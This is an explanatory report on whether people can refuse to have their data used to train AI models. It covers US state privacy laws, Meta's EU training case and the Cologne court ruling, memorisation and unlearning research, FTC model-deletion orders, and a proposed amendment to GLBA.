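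California's law does not include a general right to refuse training. The right to stop sales and sharing does not help much when a developer trains its own model on its users' chats, because the data need not leave the company. GLBA's opt-out has the same gap. The right to limit the use of sensitive information might cover some chats, such as those about health, but users would have to rely on the developer to recognise which parts of a long conversation were sensitive. The law also has a broader principle that companies should use data only for purposes connected with the reason they collected it. King and colleagues expect regulators to find this hard to enforce against products designed to use as much data as possible.

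Some newer state laws require companies to disclose training but don't give people a right to stop it. California's Training Data Transparency Act, which took effect in 2026, requires developers to publish summaries of the data used to train their models. King and colleagues expected it to achieve little because the summaries are only "high level" and the law is hard to enforce. People can learn from such a summary that a model was trained on users' conversations, but not whether their own were included.

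Connecticut's requirement applies to privacy notices, which are at least addressed to the people whose data is involved. Since 1 July 2026, companies covered by the state's privacy law have had to state clearly in them whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. BCLP's *Connecticut quietly adds AI disclosure mandate to consumer privacy law* notes that the duty applies to a wide range of companies that operate nationally, so it could also reveal training by businesses that most people do not think of as AI developers. The amendments also lowered the threshold for coverage, which will probably bring in many more businesses, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*.

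The same Connecticut amendments require a company to get a person's consent before selling their sensitive data, as Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute* explains, but the new duty for training is only to disclose it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Privacy and Cybersecurity Client Alert* also lists a new provision on companies that change their privacy practices retroactively. Banks remain exempt from the state's privacy law, so these rules would not require a Connecticut bank to tell customers if it trained a language model on their messages.

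## Meta's use of Europeans' posts and the right to object

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further than Connecticut's disclosure rule. A company that relies on "legitimate interests" instead of consent must first be able to justify the training, even if nobody objects, and people can still object. GLBA requires no such justification, so a US bank need not explain why a buyer needs its customers' details.

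Meta's plan to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts became the most prominent test of the European rule. Meta delayed the plan for almost a year after regulators raised concerns, then went ahead in May 2025 when a German court refused to stop it.

### The 2024 plan and the pause

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, about the plan in March 2024. In June it emailed users about a new privacy policy that would take effect on the 26th. Users could object, but the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch writes in her critical account, *AI hot mess* (2025), that Meta hid the objection form so well that news outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it.

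The campaign group noyb, founded by the privacy activist Max Schrems, asked regulators in 11 countries to intervene. It argued that the new policy would let Meta use non-public data as well as public posts. The German Federation of Consumer Organisations was similarly worried about posts that only friends could see, according to heise online's *AI training with user data*. Meta replied that it would use only public content and would not train its Llama models on content from under-18s. It said its AI would work better for Europeans if it learned from material reflecting their "cultures, languages and history".

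On 14 June the Irish regulator welcomed Meta's decision to pause, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* reported. Meta called the delay a "step backwards" for European innovation, according to DIGIT. Meta was already training AI on users' posts in the United States.

### The three-step test

The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, how the GDPR applied to AI models. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, the board treated legitimate interests as a possible basis for training but left regulators to judge each case. A company has to pass three steps:

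1. **A legitimate interest.** The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. Developing a chatbot to help users can qualify.
2. **Necessity.** Using the data must serve that interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The amount of personal data matters here.
3. **Balancing.** People's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. Regulators look at the kind of data, the possible consequences, and whether people could reasonably have expected the use.

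A company that would otherwise fail the third step can add safeguards, but the EDPB warned that measures the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards. Meta's objection form offered more than the legal minimum because, as the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner told users, it did not require reasons. Under the legal right to object, a person must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons.

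The EDPB also rejected the idea that a model is automatically anonymous because it consists of parameters. If someone could plausibly extract personal data from a model, the GDPR still applies to it. But if a company trains a model unlawfully and then shows that the model is anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Opponents might therefore gain little by winning their case after the training, so they had good reason to seek an urgent injunction.

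### The launch and the lawsuit

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that training would start on 27 May. It notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to the objection form, and promised to honour objections it had already received. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta had changed at the regulator's request. The notices were clearer, the notice period was longer, and the form was easier to use and worked throughout Europe. Meta had also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's output.

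The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction on 12 May. It argued that Meta had not shown the training to be necessary or proportionate, that the posts would include sensitive data, and that the safeguards would not work well. Two days later, noyb sent Meta a separate legal warning and said the company could ask users to opt in or train on anonymised data. Schrems pointed out that more than 400 million European users could each demand about €500 in damages (Foo, 2025, *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data*).

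Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta's German office, began his own urgent proceedings to keep Germans' data out of the training for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). On 23 May the Cologne court refused the injunction. Meta started training on 27 May as planned, and the commissioner dropped his proceedings the same day, citing the need for a consistent European position.

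### How the court applied the test

The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company. Because the proceedings were urgent, Meta only had to show that its account was more likely than not to be true, and the court assessed the law provisionally.

Meta easily passed the first step. It wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday, draft text and create images, all adapted to regional customs. The judges accepted that a commercial aim could be legitimate and found Meta's specific enough.

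On necessity, the association suggested that Meta could use anonymised or artificially generated data, or only people's conversations with its AI. It also argued that Meta had to justify each item of data. The judges saw no reliable alternative that would serve Meta's purpose equally well. They reasoned that if the law allowed AI training on the basis of legitimate interests, a court could not set conditions that no developer could meet. That is a sensible limit on the necessity test, but it also lets a company defend a very large collection of data by pointing out that AI needs a lot of it.

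The balancing step was harder. In Meta's favour, the posts were already public and search engines could find them, so training on them was unlikely to cause people new trouble at work or with friends. Against Meta, the judges recognised that a model may memorise and repeat personal details, and that removing data after training is difficult. They gave considerable weight to the safeguards. Meta removed some identifying details, though both sides agreed that this did not make the data anonymous. Users could make their posts private, or keep them public and object. They had about six weeks to decide, and the judges thought an average user would find the objection form straightforward.

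The judges held that anyone who posted publicly from 26 June 2024 should have expected their posts to be used for AI training, because Meta had announced its original plan by then. People who had posted earlier could not reasonably have expected this, so for their posts the judges relied mainly on the chance to object.

Both parts of this reasoning favour the company. Meta's announcement changed what users were supposed to expect, even though Meta suspended the plan almost at once. Someone who posted in 2012 and missed the 2025 notices had, in practice, no more say than a bank customer who threw away a GLBA notice. Unlike the bank customer, the German user still benefited from the filters and the removal of identifying details, which applied whether or not anyone objected.

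### Whose data an objection covers

Lena, a hypothetical German user with one public Facebook account, objected in time, but her friends and her running club did not. The Cologne case did not cover her chats with Meta's AI, because the association had limited its claim to posts.

| Data about Lena | Does her objection keep it out of training? | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Her public posts from 26 June 2024 | Yes | She should have expected training |
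| Her older public posts | Yes | She could not have expected it, but could object |
| A friend's public post about her | No, only the friend can object | Little risk of harm |
| A photo of her on the club's public page | No, and the club has no way to object | Little risk of harm |
| Her chats with Meta's AI | Yes | Not considered |

Lena can still ask her friend to object or to delete the post, as the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) suggests. She would need to object separately for any second account not linked to her first. Private messages are outside the programme, but Pesch found in Meta's explanation of the form that Meta may train on a message if anyone in the conversation shares it with Meta's AI.

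People who have never used Facebook are in the same position as Lena with her friend's post. The judges admitted that neither the form nor the privacy settings helped these people. They allowed the training anyway because they thought a detail that appeared only once in a huge data set was unlikely to resurface in the model's answers. This is probably true of most passing mentions. It is less reassuring for someone many people post about, such as a local politician or the victim of a notorious crime, because models are more likely to reproduce details that recur in their training data.

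### Sensitive data

The GDPR generally bans the use of data that reveals sensitive information, such as a person's health, religion or political opinions. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. The judges accepted that Meta's training data was certain to include such information.

One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It applies if Lena wrote about her illness in a public post, but not if a friend did, because only Lena can give up the protection.

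For the friend's post, the Cologne judges relied on a 2019 decision about search engines by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. Under that decision, a search engine has to deal with sensitive material in its results only after the person concerned asks it to. The judges thought the same rule should apply to untargeted AI training. They added that EU lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in AI and could hardly have meant to make training on large data sets impossible.

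This is the least secure part of the ruling. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects a mixed data set as a whole and can't separate the sensitive items, the ban applies when even one of those items isn't covered by an exception. The Cologne judges replied that the earlier case concerned personalised advertising, but they acknowledged that a court holding a full trial might need to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The comparison with search engines also has a practical weakness, because Lena can search for her own name and complain about what she finds, but she has no similar way to discover that her friend's post is in a training set.

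### Criticism of the ruling and a second lawsuit

The association had also argued that Meta would break the EU's Digital Markets Act by combining data from Facebook and Instagram. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, told Pesch that the judges had said the plan would clearly break this law. The next day the judges decided that the Act only stopped Meta from linking the same person's data across the two services, not from putting everyone's posts into one pool.

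Pesch also thinks the judges relied too heavily on the Irish regulator's statement, a single page that appeared only the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. Her criticism is fair, particularly since the statement describes Meta's improvements without declaring the training lawful. She still credits Meta with giving users more control than its rivals had. Many users of X, formerly Twitter, learned from a viral post that the company was training its AI model on their tweets.

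A Dutch foundation, SOMI, tried again in June 2025 at the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein. The court rejected the application on 12 August because SOMI had known about the plan since April and waited too long to seek an urgent order. It did not decide whether the training was lawful.

### How many people knew, and how many wanted it

noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. According to noyb (2025), 27% had not heard of Meta's plans, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. The share was 10% among men and 4% among women.

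Meta's notices had reached fewer people than the news coverage. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% recalled hearing from Meta at all. These figures are not much better than one survey's result for the bank notices of 2001. Some people had presumably seen Meta's message and forgotten it, but it would then have been little help to them in deciding whether to object.

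The 7% figure calls for caution, partly because noyb was campaigning against the programme and considering a class action when it published the survey. The other 93% may also include people who did not actively want the programme but did not mind it. The legal test concerns what users could reasonably expect rather than what they want. The figure for awareness is more relevant to that test, though hearing about the plan in 2025 does not show that people expected it when they wrote their older posts.

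noyb applied the German result to all 274 million Meta users it counted in the EU and concluded that at least 68 million had never heard of the change. One country's survey cannot support such a precise total. The true number could be higher, since the court case and the dispute with the Hamburg commissioner may have made the plan better known in Germany than elsewhere.

Meta must know how many people objected, because it has to keep their posts out of its training data, but there seems to be no public count.

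### What regulators have done since

The Irish regulator required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working. The regulator has not announced a finding on whether the training was lawful. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* describes the regulator's engagement with Meta as ongoing. The regulator also has an open formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models.

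The Data Protection Commission dealt with LinkedIn in much the same way as Meta. The *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that LinkedIn proposed in March 2025 to train AI on its European members' data from that November. After the regulator raised concerns, LinkedIn agreed to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, improve its notices, and do more to exclude under-18s. It also added filters to avoid sensitive material, such as posts about trade unions. The regulator wrote that it had not approved the training or found it compliant, but saw no need for further action "at present".

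LinkedIn's changes show how the duty to justify can reduce the use of members' data, even for members who never saw a notice. The changes also suggest that a company's first estimate of the data it needs may be too high, which is a reason to examine necessity more closely than the Cologne court could in urgent proceedings. Under GLBA, a bank can choose to share a shorter customer list, but no regulator will ask whether a shorter list would be enough.

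The weakness of this approach is that much of it happens in private. Meta's and LinkedIn's users cannot read a reasoned decision explaining why the training passed the test, and when a regulator has neither approved nor forbidden a programme, everyone is unsure of the law.

### The proposal to change the law

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to settle part of the question in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) describes a new provision, Article 88c, that would allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. The provision would keep the necessity and balancing steps and give people an unconditional right to object. Companies would also have to keep sensitive data out of AI data sets as far as possible, according to Arendt's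 *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*.

Article 88c would have made little difference in the Cologne case, where Meta passed the first step easily and already let people object without giving reasons. A second proposal, to create an exception for sensitive data in AI development, would have mattered more because it would replace the strained comparison with search engines. It also weakens the Cologne judges' argument that lawmakers had seen no need for such a rule.

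The EU's privacy regulators supported Article 88c in February 2026 on condition that it included safeguards, but national governments were less supportive. In comments published in the Council of the European Union's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected that special rules for one technology would undermine a law meant to apply equally to all technologies. By 15 April, a compromise text among the governments explicitly opposed adding the article, according to Agence Europe (2026).

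Agence Europe went too far when it wrote in a headline that this "definitively closes door" to AI's use of personal data. Without Article 88c, companies could still rely on the general legitimate-interests rule, as Meta did, but they would have to keep defending the first step case by case. Barczentewicz (2026) argued in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the governments' approach left too much power with regulators who already read the law too strictly.

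The governments' text is only a negotiating position, and the European Parliament must also agree before the law can change. There is no sign that the governments and Parliament had adopted the AI provisions by early December 2026, so companies training on Europeans' posts still appear to face the same three-step test as Meta did.

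## What opting out can undo once data is shared or a model is trained

Bank customers can opt out of data sharing at any time, but doing so affects only future sharing. In its 2012 consumer leaflet *Privacy Choices for Your Personal Financial Information*, the FTC warns that anything a company shared before the customer opted out "cannot be retrieved".

Suppose Anna's bank sells its list of mortgage customers to a furniture retailer in March and she opts out in June. The bank must leave her off the next list, but Regulation P does not require the retailer to return the March list, so the retailer can keep it and continue writing to her. Her opt-out should also stop the retailer from passing her details on, though someone would first have to tell the retailer that she opted out.

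AI training is better than this in one respect, because a developer that trains on its own users' chats holds both the chats and the model. Anna has one company to deal with instead of a chain of buyers. Developers also replace their models regularly and can leave her chats out of the next one, as Anthropic promises to do with stored chats when a user turns training off.

A trained model is worse in another respect, because it has no row for Anna that could be deleted. The retailer could delete her row from its list in seconds if it wanted to. And if the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, Anna has no more control over the copies than she has over the March list.

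### What a model retains about a person

Researchers say a model has memorised a piece of its training data if it can reproduce it, and they use "extraction" to mean getting the model to do so. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested for memorisation in Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. They searched that text for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet), checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine items. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens (words or parts of words) that immediately preceded an item in the original document and had it generate the most probable continuation.

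The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. Email addresses were reproduced most often, at nearly 20% for the largest model, while phone numbers stayed below 5%.

These figures probably overstate the danger. Someone who already has the 80 tokens before a phone number usually has the page it came from. A model can also produce an email address that was not in its training data. If the text mentions Anna Schmidt and her employer, "anna.schmidt@" is a reasonable continuation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends comparing the results with those for similar text that was not in the training data, which Subramani and colleagues' main experiment did not do.

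*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the apparent leakage was guesswork, using other models and 32 languages. The largest model tested completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. When it got an email address right, the preceding text had already revealed about 90% of the address on average, compared with 50% when it failed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers excluded cases with such strong clues, the success rate fell to almost zero.

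Models do reproduce some training data without guessing, though. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes giving an older model, GPT-J-6B, a blank email header 5,000 times. Its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data, though the header had no name to build an address from. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got four commercial models to output varying amounts of text from copyrighted books despite the companies' safeguards. But well-known books and the addresses of busy Enron employees probably appear many times in training data, whereas Anna's chat about a diagnosis presumably appears once, so a stranger is unlikely to extract it. Outside researchers can't check this properly because they don't have the chats to compare with the model's output.

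### Taking data out again

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The surest method is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models. Developers do train new models from scratch, but they could not afford to do so every time someone withdrew consent.

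*Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed a method that requires less computation. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each model is trained on its shard in slices, and the developer saves a copy before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the record was added.

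Suppose a bank has a million customers' records, and training on all of them costs $1 million. The bank splits the records into 20 shards of 50,000, each costing $50,000 to train on. If Anna asks the bank to remove her record, it retrains only on her shard, which costs $50,000 instead of $1 million. If each shard is divided into ten slices costing $5,000 each and her record is in the last one, removing it costs only $5,000. The average cost of removing a record from a random slice is $27,500.

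The savings shrink quickly as more people ask, because their records are scattered across the shards. The table does not account for slices, and its figures are for a bank that handles all the requests together.

| Removal requests | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $50,000 |
| 10 | 8.0 | About $400,000 |
| 100 | 19.9 | About $994,000 |

A hundred people are only 0.01% of the bank's customers. If 5% objected, as customers supposedly did in 2001, the bank would have 50,000 requests and would save nothing by using shards. It would do better to wait and leave all 50,000 customers out of its next model.

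Splitting the data into shards can also make the product worse, since each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that the method works well for simple tasks but must be combined with other techniques on complex ones to limit the loss of accuracy. Chatbots handle some of the most complex tasks, and they benefit from a single model trained on a very wide range of text.

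Approximate methods adjust the trained model's parameters until it stops producing the unwanted information. This takes much less computation, but the information may remain in the model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared the numbers that language models compute internally as they process text, before and after unlearning. They found that a simple linear method could still recover information about the "forgotten" data from these numbers after unlearning. Models that retained more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data.

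Hiding facts about Anna may be enough if her only worry is that a stranger will ask a chatbot about her, and if the developer controls all access to the model. It offers much less protection if people can download the model and examine its internals. If she objects to her data being used to build the product at all, hiding a few facts does not address her complaint.

### When a regulator orders a model deleted

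The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes avoided these technical problems by making a company destroy the whole model. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the Commission's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had deceptively collected Facebook users' data to target political advertising. The order covered any algorithm that came "in whole or in part" from that data.

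In the next case, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, allegedly turned on face recognition by default for all its mobile users in 2017. According to the FTC, it later told them that it would not use the feature unless they turned it on, but only people in the European Union and three US states had a choice. Everyone else had it on and couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Meanwhile, Everalbum used faces from users' photos to develop technology that it sold to businesses.

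Under the settlement, which the FTC finalised in 2021, Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos, the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without express consent. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and face data and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026).

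Later orders varied in what they required companies to delete. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its subsidiary Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' permission. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), the Commission had not alleged that any such algorithm existed. Wilf-Townsend describes a 2023 order against the camera maker Ring that excused the company from deleting models where deletion was "technically infeasible". In a case that year over children's Alexa recordings, Amazon could keep the models it had already trained. It only had to stop using recordings for training once the law required it to delete them, so the order worked much like a late opt-out.

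All of this rests on settlements, because when Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion and no statute specifically provided for it. He thinks the remedy has been reasonable so far but objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company would have to destroy a model trained on a vast dataset because a tiny part of the data was unlawful, even if that part added nothing to the model. He wants judges to consider how culpable the company was, whom deletion would hurt, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

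*Position* (2026), a paper mainly about copyright, raises the opposite problem. If a company that has already released a model only has to delete the source files, it keeps most of what it gained, and breaking the rules may be cheaper than paying for a licence. Both arguments are sound, but they suit different cases. Destroying a model is easier to justify when, as with Everalbum, users supplied much of the material for a specialised product, but it would be hard to justify destroying a general chatbot over one person's messages.

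The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid, which had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with location data and other information. The FTC alleged that OkCupid's privacy policy had promised users notice and a chance to opt out of such sharing, but that they got neither. OkCupid's founders had invested in the outside company, and OkCupid set no formal limits on how that company could use the photos.

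The settlement bans OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but does not require any deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures" but said all options remained open.

The recipient was Clarifai, a face-recognition company, which had obtained the photos in 2014. The Commission did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. In April 2026 the company said it had deleted the photos and any models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). *The Law of Stop* explains that outsiders can't easily confirm that a model is gone, because a company can copy the parameters quickly and further training can make a later version hard to recognise.

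None of these orders would help someone who missed a lawful notice. If Anna leaves a chatbot's training switch on and regrets it two years later, the developer has not deceived her or broken a rule, so a regulator has no reason to order the model changed or deleted.

### Effects on people who said no

A bank can train a model on Tom's records and use it to make predictions about Maria, another customer. Lacker argued that when a bank shares one customer's data, nobody else is affected. That was roughly right for mailing lists, since a retailer that buys Tom's address can't use it to write to Maria, but it doesn't hold for model training.

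Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of customers who allowed it. Of these customers, 400 cancelled a gym membership and started paying a physiotherapist, and 300 of those 400 stopped receiving a salary within a year. The model would then give anyone with this pattern a 75% chance of losing their salary within a year. Maria refused to let the bank train on her records, but she has just cancelled her gym membership and started paying a physiotherapist. The bank already holds her payment records, so it can apply the model to them and perhaps lower her credit limit. Wilf-Townsend notes that such predictions can harm people whose data was never in the training set, and can concern matters they would rather keep private, such as their health or religion.

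Maria's choice hardly affects the prediction. If she had been one of the 300 and had withdrawn, the model would have 299 cases out of 399, or 74.9%. Other people's choices matter much more. If an opt-in rule had left only 20 of the 400 in the data, and 15 had lost their salaries, the estimate would still be 75%, but its margin of error would grow from about 4 percentage points either way to about 19. The bank would have less reason to rely on the estimate. So the default matters to Maria even though she would refuse under either rule.

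Some of these effects are welcome, such as better protection against fraud. They still undermine Lacker's argument, because Tom has no reason to consider Maria when he decides what his data is worth.

One person's choice can also change what a model reveals about someone else. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and trained ten copies of a model on increasing numbers of them. They prompted every copy with the same 25,000 snippets of web text and counted the addresses it produced. The copy trained on half the addresses produced 57, and the one trained on all of them produced 283. Addresses included from the start also became easier to extract as others were added, in one case by a factor of more than seven.

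The researchers then simulated opt-outs by deleting the addresses that a model had output and retraining it. The retrained model output different addresses, and it took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, while retraining without removing anything exposed fewer, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the result. The newly exposed addresses seem to have been nearly memorised all along.

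This finding complicates any scheme based on individual choice, because Anna's objection could expose Tom. But the researchers worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, and tested only email addresses. Their results also suggest that removing personal details on a large scale helps, since models trained on fewer addresses revealed fewer in total.

### How much one record matters

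A developer can reply that a single record makes almost no difference to a large model, and that filtering removes most of the details that could hurt anyone. The first point is true of the model's capabilities, as Maria's 74.9% illustrates, but it is less reassuring to the few people whose details the model has memorised. It is also a reason to honour objections, since a developer loses almost nothing by leaving one person out of the next model.

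Filtering works best on information with a recognisable format. Subramani and colleagues strongly recommend filtering, but their detectors flagged about 1.28 million strings in Pythia's training text as ordinary US phone numbers, of which they estimate only about 278,000 were genuine. They did not measure how many real numbers the detectors missed. A description of somebody's divorce has no format to search for, and a filter that removed everything personal from chats would remove much of what makes them useful for training.

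Large numbers of refusals raise a different problem, because the people who remain may not be typical. There is little direct evidence on who refuses AI training, but in noyb's German survey 10% of men and 4% of women were in favour. If there were equal numbers of men and women and only those in favour opted in, 71% of the contributors would be men. Under an opt-out rule with 5% objecting, men would make up only 53% even if every objector were a woman. Opt-in can therefore skew the data far more, because it leaves out so many more people.

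A skewed set of chats might make a chatbot worse at understanding questions from under-represented groups. The developer could give these groups' chats more weight or pay more of their members to take part, but it would first need to collect more personal data to learn who belongs to which group.

Removing data after training could add to the imbalance. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) explains that retraining in shards is faster when the developer knows in advance which groups are likely to ask for deletion. The developer could then put those groups' records together, so that most requests affected only a few shards. But if many people in those groups asked, the models trained on those shards would lose much of their data, and the combined system might serve the groups' remaining members less well.

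## Bills in Congress on financial data and AI training

Training is hard to undo, so the rules that apply beforehand matter more. In April 2026, House Republicans introduced two privacy bills that would change many of those rules. The GUARD Financial Data Act would amend GLBA, and the SECURE Data Act would create a national privacy law for many companies outside finance. Neither includes a general right to refuse AI training. Some senators have proposed requiring consent for AI training, but Congress has not passed any of these bills.

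### What GUARD would change for bank customers

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced GUARD on 21 April with three other Republicans, including the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee. PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There's a Catch* (2026) describes the bill as a possible trade: consumers would get much stronger rights, and financial companies a single national set of rules. The bill itself (U.S. House of Representatives, *GUARD Financial Data Act*, 2026) offers consumers less than that description suggests.

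The bill keeps the opt-out for ordinary data sharing, so companies could still treat a customer's silence as permission. Customers could object at any time, as Regulation P already allows. The House Financial Services Committee's *Section-by-Section*, a summary of the bill, acknowledges that this provision only writes the existing regulation into the statute. Regulators could then no longer remove the right on their own.

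The right to deletion is new, but only former customers would have it, not current customers or people whose loan applications were rejected. If Anna closed all her accounts and asked her bank to delete her data, the bank would normally have 45 days to respond. It could keep whatever it still needed for purposes such as preventing fraud or obeying other laws. An earlier bill, H.R. 1165, would have gone further. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have established a right to deletion for individuals and extended customers' protections to people such as rejected applicants.

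GUARD's deletion right covers personal information the bank holds, but the bill does not mention models trained on that information. The bank would probably delete Anna's records and keep the model, arguing that the model's parameters do not identify her.

Privacy notices would have to cover new subjects, including how long the company keeps data and whether any of it goes to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. They would also have to give "categories of practices" in the company's use of AI to collect, process and use personal information. This would partly fill the gap in the 2009 form, which has no row for in-house training. But a bank might comply by writing that it uses AI "to prevent fraud and personalise services", which would not tell Anna whether it trains models on her purchases, and the bill would give her no right to object if it does.

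### The limit on use that disappeared

Huizenga's earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To make improvements to title V of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (2026), was broader than the bill in the way that matters most for AI. It is dated 12 March, less than six weeks before he introduced the bill.

| Provision | March draft | April bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must limit | Collection, use, retention and disclosure | Collection and disclosure |
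| The standard | Necessary for "legitimate business, legal, or regulatory purposes" | "Adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each purpose of collection or disclosure |
| Purposes listed in the notice | Why the company collects, uses and discloses data | Categories of purposes for collecting and disclosing it |
| AI in the notice | "Policies and practices" | "Categories of practices" |
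| Sensitive data | No special rule | Consent before collection or disclosure to outside companies |
| State privacy laws | Would no longer apply | Would no longer apply |

Suppose Anna's bank collected data on her card payments to process them, and now wants to use that data to train a model that predicts her spending. Under the draft, the training would have had to be necessary for a legitimate business purpose. Most banks could have argued that it was, since selling products to customers is a legitimate business. But a regulator could at least have asked whether the model needed ten years of Anna's pharmacy purchases. Similar questions from the Irish regulator led LinkedIn to train on fewer kinds of data from a shorter period.

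Under the April bill, a regulator would have no grounds to question a bank for training a model in-house on records it already has, because this neither collects nor discloses data. For future payments, the bank could list developing AI models among its purposes for collecting data. The bill's limit on collection would then allow whatever data such a model reasonably needed. That could be a great deal, because models like Revolut's learn from almost everything a customer does.

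The bill limits collection only by reference to the company's purposes. The Congressional Research Service and PYMNTS both make it sound stricter by tying the limit to what a product or service requires, which would resemble the CFPB's rule for apps that collect bank data. PYMNTS also writes that the bill would move GLBA towards regulating how companies use and retain data, which describes the March draft better than it describes the bill.

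The limit on disclosure may also have little effect. Under a clause that was not in the draft, the limit does not prevent disclosures "as otherwise permitted or required" by GLBA's privacy provisions. Those provisions permit a bank to sell a customer list after giving notice and a chance to opt out, so the bank could argue that the limit never applies to such sales. A court might reject that argument because it would leave the limit with almost no effect. Both versions also exempt sharing with service providers and joint-marketing partners.

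### Whether card payments count as sensitive

GUARD's opt-in rule would require a company to get a consumer's consent before collecting sensitive information or disclosing it to an outside company. The bill defines consent as "a clear affirmative act" that signifies "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous agreement". Silence would not meet this definition. A pre-set switch beside a large "Accept" button, like the one Anthropic used in 2025, might not meet it either, though the bill does not mention such designs. Unlike North Dakota's law, the bill does not expressly stop a bank from turning away people who refuse consent.

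The list of sensitive information has three parts:

- "nonfinancial information" that discloses a person's race or ethnic origin, religious belief, health diagnosis, sexual orientation, or citizenship or immigration status
- genetic or biometric data disclosed to identify a particular person
- location data precise to within 1,750 feet, about a third of a mile.

Ordinary transaction records almost certainly do not qualify. The first part covers only nonfinancial information, and the bill keeps GLBA's existing definition, under which information "resulting from any transaction with the consumer" is financial. If Anna pays a cancer clinic by card, her bank could sell a record of the payment unless she had opted out. But the bank would need her consent to record her phone's location at the clinic through its app or to sell that record, even though both records would suggest the same thing about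 her health.

The word "nonfinancial" could cause more trouble. Regulation P treats anything a consumer tells a company to get a financial product as financial information. Under that definition, a diagnosis disclosed on an insurance application would not count as sensitive, and the opt-in rule would cover very little beyond biometrics and location. Regulators would probably avoid a reading that defeats the rule's purpose, but the wording is open to dispute.

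Even when information counts as sensitive, the opt-in rule applies only to collecting it and sharing it outside the company, so a bank that already held it lawfully could train a model on it without asking the customer.

### The SECURE Data Act and chatbots

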